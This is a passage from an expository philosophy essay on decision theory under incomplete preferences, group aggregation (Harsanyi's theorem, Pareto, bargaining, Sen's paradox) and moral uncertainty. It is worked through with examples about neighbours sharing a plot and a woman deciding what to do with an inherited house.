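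It is hard to see how the new reason created by commitment could be strong enough to settle a hard choice. Slightly improving one option doesn't settle such a choice, so a small new reason wouldn't either. Chang might say that commitment changes how much an existing feature counts, rather than adding a separate reason. In that case the person is discarding the weightings that favor the other option, which is very close to what Levi means by resolving the conflict. Chang and Levi would still disagree about whether an act of will can do this or whether it takes further inquiry.

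Chang adds that a person can undo a commitment the next moment if they can no longer stand behind it. This fits how people change their minds about careers and fiancés, but it seems to remove the protection that a binding commitment offered. A job seeker who commits to B, loses the commitment and then drifts into A has again given up A+ for A.

Her paper considers only choices between two options, where maximality and E-admissibility agree except over ties. When C is also an option, the accounts could lead to different advice. If C is on a par with both A and B, nothing in the idea of parity seems to stop the job seeker from committing to the office job, whereas Levi would have them rule it out before asking what they are willing to stand behind.

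## What if the members are different people?

Ruth and Tom own an empty plot between their houses and must decide how to use it. Option A is a workshop, which only Ruth would use, and B is an orchard, which only Tom wants. C is a parking space that would be somewhat useful to both. A+ is the workshop with a bench outside that both would enjoy a little. Ruth's utilities are the u₁ scores from the earlier table and Tom's are the u₂ scores: 10 and 0 for the workshop, 0 and 10 for the orchard, 4 and 4 for the parking space, and 11 and 1 for the workshop with the bench.

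Neither Ruth nor Tom is torn. Ruth ranks the options A+, A, C, B, and Tom ranks them B, C, A+, A. They agree only that the workshop is better with a bench (A+ over A).

When the members of a utility set stand for different people, the unanimity rule's strict ranking is the Pareto order, because "nobody is worse off" means that no one's function gives a lower score. For Ruth and Tom, this order leaves some pairs of options unranked, even though each of them could rank every pair without hesitating.

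The Pareto order leaves more pairs of options unranked in larger groups. If ten people each preferred one of two options at random, they would all agree once in 512 times on average. Real preferences are less random, but a large group can't expect the Pareto order to settle much of what its members argue about.

### Agreements between pairs

People can fill the gaps by settling their differences two at a time. In the theory of multiperson utility, Shapley and Baucells assign preferences to coalitions as well as to individuals. A coalition can be any part of the group, and its preferences may be incomplete. Under the extended Pareto rule, which the coalitions follow, if two coalitions with no member in common both rank p at least as high as q, so does their combined coalition, and its preference is strict if either of theirs is.

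Suppose a third neighbour, Mei, also has a say in the plot. Ruth and Tom have agreed to count each of Tom's points as two of Ruth's, so as a pair they rank plans by u₁ + 2u₂. Tom and Mei have agreed to count each of Mei's points as three of Tom's. When Mei is indifferent between two plans, the extended Pareto rule requires the whole group to rank them as Ruth and Tom do, so Tom's points must count double Ruth's in the group too. Likewise, when Ruth is indifferent, the group must rank the plans as Tom and Mei do, so Mei's points must count three times Tom's. The group therefore has to rank all plans by u₁ + 2u₂ + 6u₃, although Ruth and Mei have never discussed how their interests compare.

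Shapley and Baucells call this a "no arbitrage" condition, because the rates must be consistent with one another, as exchange rates between currencies must be. If Ruth and Mei did negotiate and settled on a rate of four, at least one of the three pairs would have to change its rate. In general, n people need n − 1 agreements, provided that these link everyone. A village of 100 people would need agreements between 99 of its 4,950 possible pairs.

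The agreements can also be among more than two people. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, prove that if two coalitions have complete preferences and share a member, their union also has complete preferences. In their example with seven people, complete preferences for the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 5, 6} and {4, 7} are enough to give the whole group complete preferences.

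This requires that each person has some pair of prospects that everyone else is indifferent between. Otherwise there may be no plans that affect Ruth and Tom but leave Mei indifferent. Baucells and Samet give a counterexample with four people, in which the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4} have complete preferences but all four together do not. The condition also limits the size of the group, because at most three people can have independent interests over lotteries with four outcomes. Ruth, Tom and Mei could therefore satisfy it with the four options for the plot, but a larger group could not.

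All the difficulty lies in getting the pairs to agree, and the theorem provides no method for doing that. Sometimes it is easier than it looks. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria*, find that when options have several attributes, agreement between pairs on a single attribute can be enough under some conditions. Narens and Luce (1983) observe that as two people get to know each other, they increasingly agree about whose preference is stronger, as when someone gives way because a thing means more to their spouse. But Ruth might also have accepted her rate because Tom is stubborn and she was tired. The extended Pareto rule would then pass that rate on to Mei and anyone else connected to them.

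### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi arrived at weighted sums by a different argument. His 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, begins with the failure of the older idea that social welfare is the sum of everyone's measurable utility. Economists had been advised to replace that sum with whatever function their values suggested. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem rules out most of those functions.

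Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state it as follows. Suppose each person i has complete preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with utility function uᵢ, and that society's preferences do too, with utility function u₀. Then society ranks p at least as high as q whenever everyone does if and only if

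u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where γ is a constant and none of the weights θᵢ is negative. If society only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, the formula still holds but some weights can be negative.

The proof uses the cones from the representation theorem. Any change that everyone regards as an improvement must count as an improvement for society, so such a change can never lower u₀. The functions with that property form the cone generated by u₁ to uₙ, which consists of their weighted sums, up to an added constant.

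So the Pareto principle already restricts society to weighted sums, and completeness forces it to pick one. If Ruth's utility has weight 1 and Tom's has weight r, the workshop with a bench comes first when r is below 11/9 and the orchard comes first when r is above it. The parking space never comes first. A society that leaves r open can't rank A+ against B, and one that allows every weighting is back to the Pareto order. (Danan and colleagues also let each person have a utility set, a case that Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, develop further.)

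Many philosophers consider the theorem the best argument for adding up people's welfare. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) say that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took the summing for granted, and that Harsanyi finally gave compelling arguments for it. But the argument requires society to have a complete ranking, which is a strong assumption. If a single person can reasonably have no view about how work compares with family, it is hard to see why a society whose members disagree must have a view about everything. Society does have to act, but it can do so without a complete ranking, as Levi argued individuals can.

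### Comparing Ruth's utility with Tom's

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't specify the weights. Even "equal weight" for Ruth and Tom has no meaning until someone has put their utilities on a common scale, and, as the tripling of u₂ showed, their preferences don't determine one. The Pareto order avoids this problem because it doesn't require comparing a gain for Ruth with a loss for Tom.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, strengthened the result in a way that appears to fix the weights. As Danan presents it, Mongin considers a rule that gives a social ranking for every possible list of individual utility functions. If the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, the weights must be the same for every list. If the rule also treats people alike, everyone's weight must be equal. But the rule takes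 the utility numbers as given, so whoever assigned 10 to both Ruth's workshop and Tom's orchard had already compared Ruth's utility with Tom's.

People compare utilities between persons all the time in everyday life. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. To answer, he has to compare differences in utility, meaning how much each friend would gain. Asking which friend is worse off to begin with requires comparing levels. Summing utilities requires comparable differences but not a common zero. Maximin, the rule of doing the best for whoever is worst off, requires comparable levels.

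Anyone who can compare levels can usually compare differences too. Suppose we know two situations, one good and one bad, in each of which Ruth and Tom are equally well off. The step from bad to good is the same size for both, and we use lotteries to measure every other difference against that step, so the two scales are fully aligned. (Similarly, knowing two temperatures in both Celsius and Fahrenheit is enough to convert between the scales.) Someone who uses maximin with these utilities therefore has enough information to add them up, and must have some other reason for not doing so.

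Harsanyi thinks we compare people's utility using an "extended utility function", V. It takes a person's circumstances and the psychological characteristics that genes, upbringing and experience have given them, and returns their utility. V is the same for everyone because it expresses general psychological laws. Harsanyi admits we know very little about V and often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. He also doubts that someone who can't see the appeal of esoteric abstract art could tell whether its admirers really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But he argues that such judgements can be meaningful even when they are unreliable.

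That is a fair reply to economists who dismissed the comparisons as meaningless, but it doesn't tell us how to test them. If we replaced V with a function that gave people of Tom's character three times as much utility, the new function would predict the same choices by everyone, including Tom. To favour one function over the other, we would need evidence other than each person's choices among their own options, such as how people react to gains and losses, or the judgement of someone who knows both people being compared well.

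These utilities also may not measure well-being at all. Ruth is indifferent between the parking space and a 40 percent chance of the workshop. Perhaps the parking space would do her 40 percent as much good as the workshop, or perhaps it would do her less good and she dislikes gambling. Sen and the economist John Weymark concluded that a sum of such utilities need not be a sum of well-being, and that Harsanyi had therefore not defended utilitarianism. The philosopher Hilary Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that before decision theory the word "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity, so the objection is largely about semantics. Even if Greaves is right, this settles only how to measure Ruth's well-being on Ruth's own scale. Greaves explicitly sets aside the problem of comparing that scale with Tom's.

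### Four ways to choose

We can rule out A because both neighbours prefer A+. The other three options are Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The table compares four well-known rules for choosing among them.

| Rule | Formula | Choice for the plot | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise Σ wᵢuᵢ(x) | A+ (with equal weights) | How people's gains and losses compare, and what weight each person has |
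| Maximin | Maximise the lowest uᵢ(x) | C | How people's levels of utility compare |
| Nash bargaining | Maximise the product of all the gains uᵢ(x) − dᵢ | C (if each dᵢ is 0) | What each person gets, dᵢ, if they fail to agree |
| Majority voting | x beats y if more people prefer x to y than y to x | No winner | How each person ranks the options, and who can vote |

Maximin is associated with John Rawls, although Harsanyi notes that Rawls later defined the worst-off by their share of "primary goods" rather than by utility. We then compare what Ruth and Tom have instead of comparing their minds.

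John Nash's bargaining solution doesn't require comparing utilities between people. Tripling Tom's scores triples every product, which leaves the order unchanged, and shifting his zero point shifts his fallback dᵢ by the same amount, so his gains stay the same. But the result depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose Ruth has been storing timber on the plot, which is worth 3 to her, and will continue if there is no agreement. A+ then gives gains of 8 and 1, for a product of 8, and C gives gains of 1 and 4, for a product of 4, so the solution favors A+. Ruth benefits from the timber whether or not she had a right to put it there.

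Bargaining can even produce a comparison of utilities as a by-product. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, requires that an acceptable outcome be both equitable and efficient under some rescaling of people's utilities. Suppose Ruth and Tom can use lotteries and both fallbacks are again 0. Nash's rule now gives A+ a 5/9 chance and B a 4/9 chance, for expected utilities of about 6.1 for Ruth and 5 for Tom. If we multiply Tom's utilities by 11/9, they gain equally and no other option or lottery has a higher total, so the bargain implies a rate of 11/9. But this rate depends on which options were available, and it isn't evidence that a point for Tom matters 11/9 times as much as a point for Ruth.

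Voting uses the least information about utilities, because it ignores how much each person cares, and it gives the least guidance when there are two voters who disagree. Mei could break the tie, but three voters can also produce a cycle like the one May found among his students.

The rules also differ in how much the number of people with each utility function affects the result. Suppose ninety-nine people in a village have Tom's utilities and only Ruth has hers. The Pareto order is the same as with one Tom, but the unweighted sum now favors the orchard, with 990 points against 400 for the parking space and 110 for A+. The orchard also wins any vote by 99 to 1. Maximin still picks the parking space. Nash bargaining with lotteries falls in between, giving Ruth's workshop a 1 in 90 chance. Anyone who reads the members of a utility set as people therefore needs a separate record of how many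 people have each function.

### Does a coin flip make it fair?

Suppose the only possibilities are the plain workshop and the orchard, and society values them equally. Independence then requires society to be just as happy with the workshop as with a coin flip between the two. Mongin traces the main line of criticism of this requirement to a 1967 objection by the economist Peter Diamond. It seems reasonable for society to prefer the flip because it gives Tom an equal chance, which simply building the workshop does not.

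The opposing view is that the flip only postpones the unfairness. Once the coin has landed, one neighbour has everything and the other has nothing, just as if someone had chosen between them. And if Tom loses, he can ask for another flip, since an equal chance is still fairer than his neighbour getting the workshop for certain. A society that wanted the first flip for fairness seems to have no reason to refuse him.

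The usual answer is that Tom has already had his chance. A workshop that Ruth won in a fair coin flip is a different outcome from one she got by decree, even if the buildings are identical. This is convincing, but if the two workshops are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and society can prefer the coin flip without violating independence. The example would then show a fault in the list of options, not in Harsanyi's axioms.

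The dispute can also be described as one about whether to average before or after taking the minimum. When applying maximin to the coin flip, we could calculate each person's expected utility and then take the lowest, which is 5. Or we could take the lowest utility in each outcome and then average, which gives 0 because somebody always ends up with nothing. The first method treats a fair chance as valuable to the loser, while the second doesn't and ranks the parking space, which gives each person 4, above the flip.

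But Ruth and Tom would both rather flip the coin, since each expects 5 from it. So anyone who thinks the lottery merely postpones the unfairness may have to overrule a unanimous preference. Greaves acknowledges this, noting that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. Overruling the neighbours seems hard to justify when both understand the gamble and want to take it. It would be easier to justify if the loser stood to lose something they couldn't live without.

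Danan offers a two-stage compromise. Society first considers a range of weightings and follows them wherever they all agree. Where they disagree, it scores each option under the weighting in the range least favorable to that option, and ranks the options by those scores. If Ruth's share of the weight can be anything from a quarter to three quarters, the workshop and the orchard each score 2.5 at worst, while the flip scores 5 under every weighting. The second stage therefore ranks the flip above both, as Diamond wanted, but it gives up independence.

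None of this has much of a parallel in the job seeker's case. They might flip a coin between the research post and the part-time job, but they wouldn't owe either value a fair chance.

### Claims, consent and who counts

If the job seeker takes the research post, the same person misses evenings at home and gets the interesting work. But if Ruth gets her workshop, Tom gets nothing in return. He can complain to her, which a neglected value can't do, and his complaint may rest on something other than his score. Perhaps Ruth promised him the orchard years ago, or he paid for most of the land. Either would give Tom a much stronger claim, even if all the numbers in the table stayed the same.

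The table also leaves out consent. If Tom agrees to the workshop because Ruth gave way over the fence last year, it is all right to build it, even if the workshop itself is still worth 0 to him. A stranger would be wrong to install a bench outside the workshop without asking, even though both neighbours would like one.

Sen proved in 1970 that even very limited rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. His example about a book can be adapted to our neighbours. Tom disapproves of a certain novel and would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Ruth enjoy it. Ruth would most like Tom to read it, and would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. If Tom has the right to decide about his own reading, "nobody reads it" ranks above "Tom reads it". If Ruth has the same right, "Ruth reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Yet they both prefer Tom reading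 it to Ruth reading it, so the ranking is a cycle. Either one of the rights or the unanimous preference must be dropped. Most people would probably keep the rights, because each neighbour's preference is partly about interfering with the other.

Someone must also decide who is in the group before applying any of these rules. Under the unanimity rule, adding a person can remove rankings but never add any. If Tom were excluded, the group's ranking would be Ruth's, which is complete. So a planner who wants clear answers has an incentive to consult fewer people.

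Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help decide who should be included, because, as Greaves presents it, the theorem assumes a fixed, finite population. Its implications depend heavily on who belongs to that population. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* explores how this kind of reasoning could lead to giving animal welfare priority over human welfare, or to treating it as a moral calling to maximise the number of people who will ever exist. Someone who rejects those conclusions could dispute the theorem's axioms, or accept them and dispute who should be included.

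### When people also disagree about the facts

So far everyone has agreed about the probabilities, which was easy with coin flips. But neighbours often disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that this leaves almost no room for compromise. They considered two Bayesians, people who each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities. If the two differ in both beliefs and values, but agree that some outcome is better than another, then no third Bayesian respects all the strict preferences they share.

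For example, suppose Ruth thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the plot will flood this winter, and Tom thinks there is a 10 percent chance. On a scale where a cash prize is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, a pond is worth 0.1 to Ruth and 0.9 to Tom. Someone proposes digging a hollow that will become a pond if the plot floods and be worth nothing otherwise. Ruth values this at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and Tom at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so both would rather have a 15 percent chance of the cash prize.

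A mediator who splits every difference puts the chance of a flood at 50 percent and the value of a pond at 0.5, and so values the hollow at 0.25. The mediator would dig it, even though both neighbours oppose it.

Other ways of splitting the differences fail too. By the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's theorem, a mediator who respects all the shared preferences must value every plan at a fixed weighted average of Ruth's value and Tom's, with some weight w on Ruth's. We can apply this to three plans:

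- A cash prize if the plot floods is worth 0.9 to Ruth and 0.1 to Tom, so the mediator's probability of a flood must be 0.1 + 0.8w.
- A pond for certain is worth 0.1 to Ruth and 0.9 to Tom, so it must be worth 0.9 − 0.8w to the mediator.
- The hollow is worth 0.09 to both, so it must be worth 0.09 to the mediator.

But a Bayesian mediator multiplies the probability of a flood by the value of a pond, and so values the hollow at 0.09 + 0.64w(1 − w). This equals 0.09 only if w is 0 or 1, when the mediator has the same probabilities and values as Tom or Ruth. The 0.64 is the difference between their probabilities times the difference between their values for a pond, so the difficulty disappears if they agree about either.

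The mediator could try letting the value of a pond depend on whether the plot floods. A 1991 follow-up, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, allows this but finds that the conditions for a compromise are still very restrictive.

One response is to stop requiring that the shared preferences be respected. Ruth and Tom both reject the hollow, Ruth because she doesn't care for ponds and Tom because he doesn't expect a flood, and at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say about their own tastes, but that their beliefs about the facts deserve less deference. A mediator with a good flood forecast could combine it with both neighbours' values, and Harsanyi's theorem would then apply again.

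If Ruth and Tom have no forecast they would both trust, the group can give up completeness and keep Ruth's beliefs and values together as one member of its set and Tom's as the other. It should not add a member that averages their probabilities and separately averages their utilities, though adding an average is safe when the set contains only utilities. The added member would favor digging the hollow, so the group would lose Ruth and Tom's shared preference against digging it.

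## What if the members are hypotheses about what is right?

Priya's aunt has given her a house she doesn't need. Priya could sell it and donate the money to a malaria charity (A), let her brother Dev live in it (B), or rent it out and divide the rent between Dev and the charity (C). She has narrowed the moral question to two theories. On T₁, everyone's interests count equally, and the three options score 10, 0 and 4. On T₂, family has a special claim on her, and they score 0, 10 and 4. These are the same scores as for u₁ and u₂ in the earlier table. But Priya thinks one theory is true and the other false, and she doesn't know which. She doesn't think of them as two values she has to balance.

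### Three kinds of uncertainty

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, define this kind of doubt as uncertainty about moral matters rather than descriptive ones. Their example is Alice, who has £20 and knows it would buy four bed nets and protect eight children from malaria for two years. She still doesn't know whether she may spend it on a meal out, because she isn't sure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and more facts about bed nets wouldn't settle that.

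Only moral reflection and argument could resolve Priya's doubt, and she shouldn't count on them to do it soon. Tarsney (2017) points out in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that after centuries of debate, philosophers haven't agreed on a moral theory, or even on a method for finding one. People once accepted slavery as normal, and our descendants will probably find some of our convictions just as perverse.

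Uncertainty about one's own tastes is different. Suppose Priya offers Dev the house, but he could also rent a flat in the city. He doesn't know which he will prefer by next winter, so he would rather keep both homes available than commit to either. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, from which a person will later pick one item. Someone who knows their own tastes should value a menu exactly as much as its best item, but Dev values having both options more than having either one alone. Kreps proved that choices like Dev's can fit a model in which the person is uncertain about their future tastes.

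Suppose Dev thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he will want the flat, which would give the flat 10 points and the house 0, and a 30 percent chance of the reverse. Then the flat alone is worth 7 to him, the house alone 3, and having both available 10. He can resolve his uncertainty by waiting, or by spending a few weeks in the house. Priya can't resolve it by asking him, because he doesn't know either.

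Choices between menus do not reveal how likely Dev thinks each taste is. Sadowski (2013) explains in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that standard models of this behavior can't separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about those tastes. A 30 percent chance of a taste with 10 points at stake counts as much as a 10 percent chance of one with 30 points at stake. Ahn and Sarver show that combining menu choices with later choices can separate the two, provided the person anticipates those later choices correctly. Suppose a diner always books restaurants that serve both steak and salad, then orders steak on 30 percent of evenings. The 30 percent is the probability, and the value they put on having steak available shows how much is at stake. There is no such record for Priya's theories, because whether T₂ is true doesn't change from one evening to the next.

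Priya might instead decide to do whatever her aunt would want. Her aunt has a settled view, but Priya doesn't know what it is. Economists call this kind of problem partial identification. An observer who combines the available data with assumptions they find credible usually ends up with a set of possible values, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

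A single choice can reveal a lot or a little about a person's preferences. Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, assumes only that people like more income and more leisure. Suppose a worker can earn 100 after tax by working full time, 60 by working half time or 20 by not working, and chooses half time. If a new tax cuts only full-time income, to 90, the worker will stay half time, having already turned down full-time work at 100. But if the tax also cuts half-time income to 50, the worker could rationally choose any of the three. Manski recommends observing people in more settings or asking what they would choose in various scenarios, and Priya could likewise phone her aunt, who already knows the answer.

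The observer's task is much harder if people sometimes choose badly by their own standards. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) describe a planner who knows how many people would do well on each of two treatments but not how well people choose between them. If each treatment would work for half the population, letting people choose could succeed for anywhere from none to all of them. If each would work for 90 percent, the range is 80 to 100 percent.

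### Expected choiceworthiness

Suppose Priya has a credence of 0.7 in T₁ and 0.3 in T₂. The best-known proposal is that she should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by credence:

EC(x) = P(T₁)c₁(x) + P(T₂)c₂(x) + … + P(Tₙ)cₙ(x),

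where P(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in theory Tᵢ and cᵢ(x) is the choiceworthiness of x on that theory. Selling the house scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, giving it to Dev scores 3, and renting it out scores 4. Priya should sell.

This proposal treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about anything else. We wear seatbelts although we probably won't crash, because a crash would be so bad. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, notes that someone who thinks eating meat is probably acceptable, but might be seriously wrong, has a similar reason to give it up. In another of his examples, with higher stakes than Priya's, a lottery winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which giving to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving to family scores 10. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in a family-centered theory, on which the scores are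 40 and 60. Giving to the charity has the higher expected score, 424 to 40, although the winner thinks the family-centered theory is more likely.

Some philosophers think Priya's moral doubts have no effect on what she ought to do. Elizabeth Harman argues that ignorance of morality, unlike ignorance of the facts, can't excuse a wrong action. Brian Weatherson argues that a good person cares about things like happiness and suffering, while someone who hedges between theories is moved by rightness in the abstract, which he considers a kind of fetishism.

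In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski replies with a case in which ignoring moral doubt leads to a clear mistake. An angel who knows what is good gives Heloise a box and truthfully tells her that opening it will do something good. The box contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. On theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip −2. On theory B, the values are swapped. Heloise has a credence of one half in each theory, so she thinks each creature is equally likely to be in the box. On theory A, opening the box then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and it has the same expected value on theory B. On both theories, she should leave it shut, even though she knows that opening it will do good.

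The mistake is to use the same probabilities with both theories. If theory A is true, the box must contain an azzip, and if theory B is true, it must contain a buzzip, so opening it is worth +1 either way. The mistake affects the unanimity rule as well as expected choiceworthiness, because with the wrong probabilities both theories rank the worse option higher. Each theory needs to be paired with what Heloise would believe if it were true, much as Ruth's and Tom's beliefs about the flood had to stay with their own values.

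### Putting the theories on one scale

In the calculation for Priya, we assumed that a point on T₁ is worth the same as a point on T₂. As with Tom's utilities, we could triple T₂'s scores without changing any of its rankings, but that would change Priya's decision.

| Option | T₁ (credence 0.7) | T₂ (credence 0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected choiceworthiness with T₂ tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
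| A: sell for charity | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B: give to Dev | 0 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| C: rent and divide | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.4 |

Dev now gets the house, by 9 to 7. In general, if a point on T₂ is worth k points on T₁, B beats A whenever k is greater than 7/3. Setting k is the problem of intertheoretic comparison. It has the same form as the problem of comparing Ruth's utility with Tom's, but Ruth and Tom both exist and can tell us how they feel. One of Priya's theories has to be false, and it is hard to say what would make its scale comparable with the true one's.

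Makins distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the first, the theories share an account of what makes actions right, but their scales may still not be fixed. In the second, the theories have such different conceptions of rightness that comparing their units may not make sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes three ways to find a common scale. One is to find something the theories value equally. Suppose the charity would do 11 units of good for strangers and the house would do 1 unit of good for Dev, so that T₁ favors A by 10. If T₂ differs only in counting Dev's good 21 times over, it favors B by 21 − 11 = 10, and the original scales were right. If it counts his good 41 times over, it favors B by 30. This works because both theories assign the same value to helping strangers, but utilitarian and Kantian theories may not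 have any such value in common.

Another approach assumes that every theory places options on the same scale of choiceworthiness. T₂ and tripled T₂ are then rival hypotheses, and Priya could have a separate credence in each. But they agree about every choice and every lottery, so it is hard to see what could count as evidence for one over the other.

A more mechanical approach rescales the theories to give them equal influence before we weight them by our credences. Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst options in each choice the same size on every theory. If there are only two options, the more probable theory then always decides the choice, even if little is at stake according to that theory. Adding options can also change the exchange rate between the theories, with bad results.

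Suppose Priya faces two further choices, and write each option's scores on T₁ and T₂ as a pair. In the first choice she can have (1, 0) or (0, 10), and she takes (1, 0) because T₁ is more likely. In the second she can have (10, 0), (0, 9) or a dreadful option that scores (−40, 0). The dreadful option stretches T₁'s range to 50, so the advantage of (10, 0) on T₁ shrinks to 10/50, or 0.2. Weighted by credence, this advantage is 0.14, while the advantage of (0, 9) on T₂ is 0.3. She therefore takes (0, 9), for a total of (1, 9). Had she taken (0, 10) and then (10, 0), her total would have been (10, 10), which is better on both theories.

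Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord avoid this by equalizing each theory's variance over all possible options, including those not on offer, so the exchange rate stays the same from one choice to the next. But there are infinitely many possible options, and the variance depends on how much weight each kind of option gets. There may be no neutral way to assign those weights.

### Rules that need no common scale

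Priya could follow the theory she thinks most likely, which is T₁, but this rule is very sensitive to how she counts theories. If her credence of 0.7 in T₁ is split evenly among four versions that differ slightly in how they weigh benefits to the badly off, each version has 0.175. T₂ then becomes the most likely single theory, and the house goes to Dev.

Following the most likely theory can also lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series. Suppose Priya gives up ten points on T₂ to gain one on T₁. Then a book persuades her that T₂ is more likely, and she gives up ten points on T₁ to gain one on T₂. She is now nine points worse off on each theory than if she had declined both trades. Johan Gustafsson defended the rule but later abandoned it because of a problem with sequences of choices.

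Voting is another possibility. In a Borda count weighted by credence, an option gets 0.7 points for each rival it beats on T₁ and 0.3 for each rival it beats on T₂. A scores 1.4, C scores 1 and B scores 0.6. Tripling T₂'s scores makes no difference, because only the rankings count. But this means that a 49 percent chance of committing an atrocity counts for less than a 51 percent chance of doing something slightly wrong. MacAskill and colleagues treat expected choiceworthiness as the default and depart from it when the theories contain too little information to calculate it. Voting seems reasonable for theories that only rank options, but it discards information from theories that also specify how much better one option is than another.

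Priya could also imagine the theories bargaining, as in proposals for a "moral parliament". If the fallback is 0 for both theories and their bargaining power matches her credences, Nash's rule maximizes c₁(x)^0.7 × c₂(x)^0.3. Without lotteries, this selects C, since A and B each score 0 on one theory. With lotteries, it gives A a 70 percent chance and B a 30 percent chance. As before, changing either theory's scale doesn't change the result.

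Lotteries make much less sense here than they did for Ruth and Tom. If Priya always follows T₁, she has a 70 percent chance of doing what the true theory recommends. With the lottery, the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent. A fair chance might have been some consolation to Tom, but there is no reason to be fair to a false theory. The fallback is also unclear. If talks failed, Ruth could go on storing timber on the plot, but a theory can't act on its own.

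Priya may well be unsure which of these rules to follow, then unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the project. Philip Trammell has shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the rankings converge at higher levels, so she could be certain which option is best without settling on a rule. Andrew Sepielli argues that even if we can't take all of our uncertainty into account, considering some of it may be better than considering none. This seems right, since we rarely demand that a decision rule settle every doubt about decision rules.

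### Bringing in the person's own preferences

Makins thinks the comparison problem arises because expected choiceworthiness takes its numbers from the theories. He would instead ask Priya how much she would want each option, supposing a given theory were true. If d(x|Tᵢ) is the strength of that desire, she should maximize the sum of P(Tᵢ)d(x|Tᵢ). Suppose she would want A more than B by 10 if T₁ were true, and B more than A by 20 if T₂ were true. She should then sell the house, because 0.7 × 10 is greater than 0.3 × 20.

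The proposal also covers theories that assign no scores. The Ten Commandments, for example, prohibit bearing false witness but attach no number to it. Someone can still suppose that the prohibition is correct and ask how much they would then want to tell a friend the truth about a terrible singing voice. A theory that puts enormous stakes on a choice also no longer has to dominate the decision, because a person may not be moved that strongly even when supposing the theory is true.

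Richard Bradley has argued that we can't compare desires across suppositions, because each supposition is a standpoint from which someone evaluates things, and there is no standpoint outside them all. Makins answers that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains. It also makes sense to compare beliefs this way, for example by asking whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

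This is a good defense of the comparisons, but the proposal may not help Priya if she wants to be guided entirely by morality. She would then want B, supposing T₂, exactly as strongly as T₂ warrants, and she could not know how strongly that is without the comparison Makins hoped to avoid. He accepts that his theory is about choosing good means to one's own ends, and that such a choice may still be morally criticized. Priya may also have no exact strength of desire under each supposition, in which case she has a range of exchange rates, and so another utility set.

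In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross propose that an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to preferences that the person could permissibly have. They no longer look for a single correct exchange rate. They argue that the dominant views are too demanding, leave no room for acts that go beyond duty, and don't apply to someone who gives some credence to a theory with indeterminate values. In an abstract for a talk at the Australian National University, Horton adds that their approach avoids the problem of comparing theories.

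Suppose that Priya's permissible preferences are weighted sums of the two theories' scores, and that any k from 1 to 5 is permissible. She may then sell the house, which is best when k is below 7/3, or give it to Dev, which is best when k is above 7/3. She isn't permitted to rent it out, because C isn't best at any exchange rate. This has the same structure as Levi's E-admissibility, although Levi didn't think of the functions as hypotheses that might be true.

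The difficulty is saying which preferences are permissible. If Priya's credence in T₂ fell to 0.01, giving the house to Dev would still be best for anyone whose k was above 99. If such a preference is permissible, then even a theory that is almost certainly false can justify nearly anything it favors. If it isn't, Horton and Ross need a reason for the limit, and that reason would be at least a rough comparison between theories. Still, rough limits are much easier to defend than an exact rate.

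### Does there have to be a moral truth?

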